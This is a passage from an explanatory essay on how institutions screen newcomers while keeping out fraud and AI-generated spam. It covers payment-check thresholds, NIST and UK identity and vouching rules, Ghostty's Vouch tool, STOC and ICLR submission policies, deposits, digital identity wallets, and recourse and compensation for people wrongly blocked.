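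Graduated limits start from the same 1% risk. Suppose this is the risk that remains after the site manager has confirmed the work, since a criminal with access to a supplier's mailbox can bill for a real job. A further check that reliably exposes fraud is worth making when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the check to everyone involved:

amount × probability of fraud > cost of the check

Dividing both sides by the probability gives the limit:

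amount > cost of the check / probability of fraud

If a phone call costs £5 and there is a 1% chance of losing the payment, calling is worthwhile only for invoices above £500 (5/0.01). The company therefore pays the plasterer's £420 invoice as soon as the site manager confirms the ceiling work. His next invoice, for £1,800, has an expected loss of £18, so the clerk calls him on the number he gave the site manager in person.

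If the call exposes nine frauds in ten, the remaining risk is about 0.1%. Preparing and checking documents might cost the two sides £90, which would be worthwhile as a fraud check only for invoices above £90,000. The company may want proof of insurance for other reasons, but it doesn't need that proof to decide whether an invoice is genuine.

Criminals who knew the limit would send invoices just below it. If 100 fake invoices for £490 arrived alongside 100 genuine ones, the probability of fraud would be 50%, and under the formula the company would have to phone about anything above £10. The site manager's confirmation is the main protection against this, because a fraudster has done no plastering for the manager to confirm. The company can also limit its loss to £5,000 a month by allowing no more than ten payments without a call, and it can ring a few small suppliers at random.

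The plasterer's costs rise only as his invoices do. A mistake costs him a day's wait for a call instead of the whole sum.

Identity checks can rise in the same way. At NIST's lowest level, an applicant shows one piece of evidence. At the middle level she usually shows two, and at the highest she meets a trained member of staff and gives a fingerprint or another physical measurement. British government guidance, *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, ties the level to a service's risk of identity crime, and lets a service build confidence in a person through extra checks. One organisation can also reuse another's checks, so she doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. But even NIST's lowest level requires some evidence, so people who have none need another way to get access.

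### Vouching

Vouching replaces a document with a person the checker has reason to believe. NIST describes two kinds of helper. A trusted referee works for or with the checking organisation and has the training and authority to decide unusual cases, such as a recent change of name. An applicant reference knows the applicant and can confirm the applicant's identity or circumstances, such as homelessness or the loss of papers in a flood. The carer could bring her pastor, provided he passed an identity check at least as strict as hers.

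NIST recommends both kinds of helper but requires neither for adults. A service can therefore meet the standard without offering the carer anyone to vouch for her, or anyone with the authority to consider her case before she complains.

Britain limits who can vouch for someone's identity. *How to create a vouch as evidence of someone’s identity* (2026), from the government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, requires a voucher to know the person, prove their own identity and hold a position on a fixed list. The list includes accountants, dentists, airline pilots, school administrators and directors of limited companies. The reasoning is that such people have a reputation to lose, and a deliberately false vouch can lead to a criminal conviction. A vouch scores at most 2 for strength and can't replace a separate check for identity fraud. The government released the final version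 of the guidance in June 2026.

Relatives, partners and housemates can't vouch for someone's identity under the new rules. This prevents families from vouching for invented relatives, but the excluded people may be the only ones an isolated person knows well. A refugee in shared housing might know only other refugees, though a teacher or doctor could vouch for him. *Identity verification through Vouchsafe if I don't have photo ID*, a credit union's help page, lists family members and close friends among the people who can vouch. A service that wants its vouches certified under the new rules will have to refuse family members.

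Unlike a passport check, vouching can also reveal an application to someone the applicant knows. The carer's pastor learns that she is claiming a benefit, and a tenant's social worker learns that he is opening an account. The British record of a vouch holds a photograph, a date of birth, an address and the voucher's name. Recording the name helps detect fraud, because a checker can notice when one accountant has vouched for forty strangers.

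### Vouching for strangers' code

Some software projects use vouching to protect their reviewers' time. A chatbot can write a pull request in minutes, but a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, still has to read it. Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts pull requests from first-time contributors only after a maintainer has vouched for them, and they then need no further approval. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released a tool called Vouch that lets other projects do the same. Willison (2026) notes that it also lets contributors "denounce" very bad users, which blocks them.

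It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can combine their lists, so a newcomer trusted by one project does not have to earn trust again at the next. A shared list could also spread a mistaken denunciation to every project that copies it.

Newcomers to Ghostty can publicly ask for a vouch, so they don't need a friend in the project, but someone in the project still has to notice them. Robles and German point out that people tend to form relationships with others like themselves, so insiders who choose contributors may reproduce their own social circle, and future maintainers come from those contributors.

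A vouch gives little protection against what a trusted person does later. Chiang (2026) observes in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that two notorious attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, spread through releases from accounts that were already trusted. The xz attacker had spent more than two years earning that trust with ordinary contributions.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) proposes a lighter check in which contributors show a small sign of real engagement, such as explaining the change or answering a reviewer's question, before a maintainer spends time on the review. Genuine newcomers can do this easily, but the paper concedes that AI can fake such signs as easily as it writes the code.

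Verification systems often accept an institutional affiliation as evidence that a person is genuine. Authors who want to submit to FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, need an account on the website OpenReview. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, published on 15 October, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) warned that verification might take a couple of weeks for authors without an affiliation, and recommended that they sign up by 16 October.

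### Rationing and demonstration

An institution short of reviewers can limit how much each person submits, or ask people to show that they understand their submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is doing both for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference is doing this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each person may be an author on at most five submissions, and each submission needs a video in which an author explains it. The organisers also publish every submission under its authors' names.

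The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. In November, the public list from STOC showed 1,665. Submissions doubled despite the rules, and we can't know how many there would have been without them. A limit of five papers hardly affects newcomers, who are unlikely to have six.

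STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes with a visible author. The author may use AI to prepare slides but not to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

An author who understands her proof can record such a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn the material or read out a chatbot's script. The video therefore comes close to meeting Spence's condition for a useful signal, but cheating is easier in a recording than in a conversation because nobody can interrupt with a question. Ten minutes of live questions on each of 1,665 papers would take about 280 hours.

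Production quality doesn't count, but a talk puts some honest authors at a disadvantage, such as those who stammer or who write English better than they speak it. STOC's *Call for Papers* lets authors email the committee chair to justify an exception. It also told authors to post their papers on arXiv first, which an outsider without an arXiv endorsement might have been unable to do. STOC later explained that the organisers post the papers themselves, which appears to remove that obstacle.

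Publishing the authors' names discourages careless submissions, but it also lets reviewers see which authors are unknown. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, hides the names during review and reveals them afterwards, whether or not it accepts the paper.

ICLR's 2027 submission limits are much stricter for newcomers than for established researchers. An author may appear on up to 20 papers, but only one of them may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors, which generally means someone who has published at a major conference. At the 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its committee. Overall, their chance of acceptance was a little under 40% of that of papers with a committee author, if few of the latter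 were rejected without a full review. ICLR says many of the submissions without a qualified reviewer were nonetheless excellent.

The one-paper limit wouldn't affect most of these authors, since only about 40% of the papers came from people who had submitted several. It does affect a beginner with two good papers and no senior colleague. A beginner with a senior colleague can avoid the limit by adding that person's name, so the rule favours people with contacts. ICLR admits that it also gives qualified researchers a reason to offer their names to work they didn't do. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a computer vision conference, contain a similar rule, with a limit of 25 papers for established authors.

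Employers use demonstration when they ask for a work sample, as a customer would if they gave the self-taught programmer a trial. A long unpaid exercise excludes applicants who can't spare the time, and if it is set as homework, a chatbot can complete it. A short paid task with a conversation about it avoids both problems but costs the employer more.

### Deposits and fees

A refundable deposit costs fraudsters more than honest people if the institution usually judges correctly. Suppose an editor asks unknown writers for £20 and returns it unless the submission is obviously machine-made spam. If he misjudges 2% of genuine writers, they lose an average of 40p each. If he catches 95% of the spam, spammers lose an average of £19 per submission, or £19,000 per thousand. A non-refundable fee costs both groups the same £20 per submission, which is one reason *Clarkesworld*'s editor resisted the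 idea.

These payments deter bulk messages but do little against a fraudster who expects a large gain. A criminal trying to divert a £6,000 invoice will risk £20. An honest person with £5 in the bank can't pay at all, and one without a bank card may have no way to send the money. An institution can instead cut the reward. The software project curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws, and Chiang lists this among the responses to floods of poor submissions. Honest researchers also lose that income, but no one has to pay to submit a report.

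### Digital credentials that prove one fact

An ordinary identity check reveals much more than it needs to. A shop checking that a buyer is over 18 also sees her name, address and date of birth. With a digital credential, a trusted issuer checks her once and gives her a signed record on her phone. She can then prove one fact from that record, and the shop checks the issuer's signature without seeing the rest.

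A personhood credential proves only that its holder is a real person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out two requirements in 2024. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and websites can't link the holder's activity across sites. She would appear under a different pseudonym on each site, but she couldn't open a thousand accounts on any of them. To run more accounts, a fraudster would need to buy or borrow credentials from real people, though he could still lie under his own.

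The EU identity wallet applies the idea to official records. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents and citizens at least one wallet by late December 2026. Banks and certain other private services must start accepting it about a year later. Individuals can use it for free and choose which details to share. The regulation also requires that people who don't use the wallet can still access services by other means.

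That protection matters because a wallet doesn't help people who lack documents. States have to issue wallets at the EU's highest level of identity assurance, which normally requires official proof of identity, and most people will need a smartphone. Some issuers measure the body instead of checking documents. World, co-founded by Sam Altman, scans irises. Some people will refuse the scan, and others can't complete it. If an issuer wrongly refuses or cancels a credential, the mistake affects the person at every service that relies on that credential.

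### How the designs compare

| Design | Whom it leaves out | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to a fraudster | What it reveals | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the claim | People with no earlier contact or record | Minutes | Must control a second channel | Almost nothing | A payment or claim waits |
| Authentication by the provider | People without a domain | None | None, but he can't use someone else's domain | The domain | One repair helps every customer |
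| Graduated limits | People who can't pass the later checks | Little until the stakes rise | Many small attempts for small gains | Little at first | A small sum waits |
| Vouching | People with no eligible acquaintance | A favour and a wait | A dishonest or careless accomplice | The application, to the voucher | Find another voucher or appeal |
| Rationing | Productive newcomers without senior colleagues | None for a first submission | Loses the gain from volume | Little | Wait for the next round |
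| Demonstration | People who can't perform in the required form | Hours | Hours for each attempt | Often face, voice and accent | Depends on exceptions |
| Deposits | People without spare money | Temporary loss of the deposit | The deposit, each time someone catches him | Payment details | A refund, if the reviewer relents |
| Digital credentials | People without documents or a phone | One enrolment | Must use a real person's credential | One fact | Loss of access to many services |

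### What happens after a mistake

Recourse is a way for a wrongly blocked person to learn of the decision, contest it and have it reversed. It requires notice, because the joiner couldn't challenge a deletion she didn't know about. It also requires a reason specific enough to act on, a person with the authority to change the decision, and a deadline for the answer. A process without a deadline can be as bad as having no recourse, because the plasterer's rent comes due while his invoice is still under review.

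Many institutions reject work without explaining why. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular software projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning worthless machine-made work. The maintainers mostly gave no reason for marking or closing them. When they did, the reasons ranged from code that failed to build to "looks AI to me". Only 76 projects had marked any, and two accounted for 42% of the total. The researchers looked only for reasons posted on the pull request, so a maintainer may have explained elsewhere. The study also can't show how many contributors were honest beginners.

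A rule that blocks a submission can still allow the decision to be corrected. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written pull requests, respondents didn't favour automatically closing newcomers' pull requests suspected of being AI-assisted. Some of the rules they suggested would let an author reopen a closed pull request by supplying evidence.

NIST goes further for identity checks, requiring every service to have a process for complaints about failures and delays, make it easy to find, and assess whether it resolves problems. Services must also have a procedure for people who fail a fraud check, but NIST only recommends that a trusted referee then consider the case.

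There is little evidence of what recourse achieves, and much of it comes from reviews after the harm was done, such as the Washington State University hearings that cleared some students accused of using AI. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. A state review of 22,427 of its automatic findings concluded that 93% were wrong. Early human review could have stopped many of those accusations before the state demanded repayment and penalties. Neither case shows how many wrongly accused people never appealed.

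### Whether explanations help fraudsters

Institutions often object that explanations and exceptions help fraudsters. If a bank tells a criminal which detail gave him away, he'll correct it next time. If staff can make exceptions, he'll call them and invent a hardship. The danger is real, since attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonation in 2025, and a help desk that can restore access to honest people is an obvious target.

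Whether explaining a refusal helps criminals depends on the reason given. Telling the food bank's treasurer that his passport has expired reveals nothing useful, because a criminal holding the passport could read the date himself. Telling him which device or spending pattern triggered an alert could help a criminal. NIST's guidelines therefore have the service give a summary of the failed fraud checks to the trusted referee, who needs it to decide. The referee must record the decision, with a reason if it goes against the applicant, and the service must guard against corrupt staff. American lenders have continued to lend even though they have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s.

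An institution can estimate the cost of allowing exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it blocks 700 genuine people and 300 fraudsters, and that 490 of the genuine people and 30 of the fraudsters appeal. At £15 each, the reviews cost £7,800. If reviewers clear 90% of the genuine people who appeal, they undo 441 wrongful blocks, worth £22,050 at £50 each. If they also clear six fraudsters, at a loss of £450 each, those mistakes cost £2,700. The appeals then have a net benefit of £11,550.

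Suppose that criminals learn of the appeals, 150 of them try, and reviewers clear half. Missed fraud would cost £33,750, and the appeals would do more harm than good. The institution can still allow appeals, since it can count how many of the people it reinstates later prove to be fraudsters, but the objection is a reason to train reviewers well, keep records and require evidence, such as a call-back or a vouch, before granting an appeal.

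### Publishing errors by group

A single error rate can hide who is most affected by the errors, as it did for the mail filter that blocked newcomers far more often than established senders. An institution can't learn this from complaints, because people who don't know they were blocked don't complain. It has to check a random sample of blocked cases to find out which were genuine, and publish the results separately for groups such as new customers and second-language writers.

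Under NIST's rules, a service that matches faces automatically may wrongly reject at most one genuine person in 100 at that step. The error rate for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone may be at most 25% higher than the overall rate, so if the overall rate is 1%, no group's rate may exceed 1.25%. The service must publish its test results.

The allowance for documents is much looser. Software may reject up to 10% of genuine identity documents, and the 25% rule, which limits errors by group, doesn't apply to that step. A service at both limits would turn away about 11% of honest applicants, most of them at the document step. That is close to the rate of the best product in the GSA's study.

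Small differences also require large samples to detect. A tester would need about 28,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of telling a 1.25% failure rate from a 1% rate. Fatima and colleagues had 3,991 people in total. A published finding of no significant difference therefore means little unless the reader knows the sample size, and a small office would do better to pool its results with others that use the same product.

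### Making the institution pay

Publishing errors may embarrass an institution, but compensation raises the cost of each wrongful block. In the threshold formula, the institution's threshold fell from 10% to about 1.1% when it bore only £5 of the £50 harm. The threshold would return to 10% if the institution had to pay each wrongly blocked person the other £45.

But few people claim. If only one in five did, the payment would have to be £225 to have the same effect on the institution. The institution could instead pay £45 automatically. British broadband companies in a scheme set up in 2019 compensate customers for slow repairs this way. Automatic payment would suit the joiner, who is unlikely to demand late-payment interest from a customer she hopes to keep. The institution would pay only after a review found that she was genuine, so that fraudsters couldn't collect.

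Requiring banks to pay compensation for wrongly frozen accounts gives them another reason not to open accounts for small charities, and the charities they turned away would receive nothing unless the rule also covered refusals. A right to an account would limit such refusals.

Volunteer projects can't sensibly pay compensation, and some now have less to lose by turning newcomers away. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that maintainers of the Godot game engine found reviewing rewarding because they were teaching people who might one day help them. They get no such return when the feedback goes to a machine. Lamb used to give new contributors priority because his projects needed programmers, but now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. Robles and German add that a maintainer with a coding agent can often make a change faster than review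 a stranger's version of it. Some projects respond by reserving a few easy tasks for beginners, which takes up maintainers' review time but gives newcomers without contacts a place to start.
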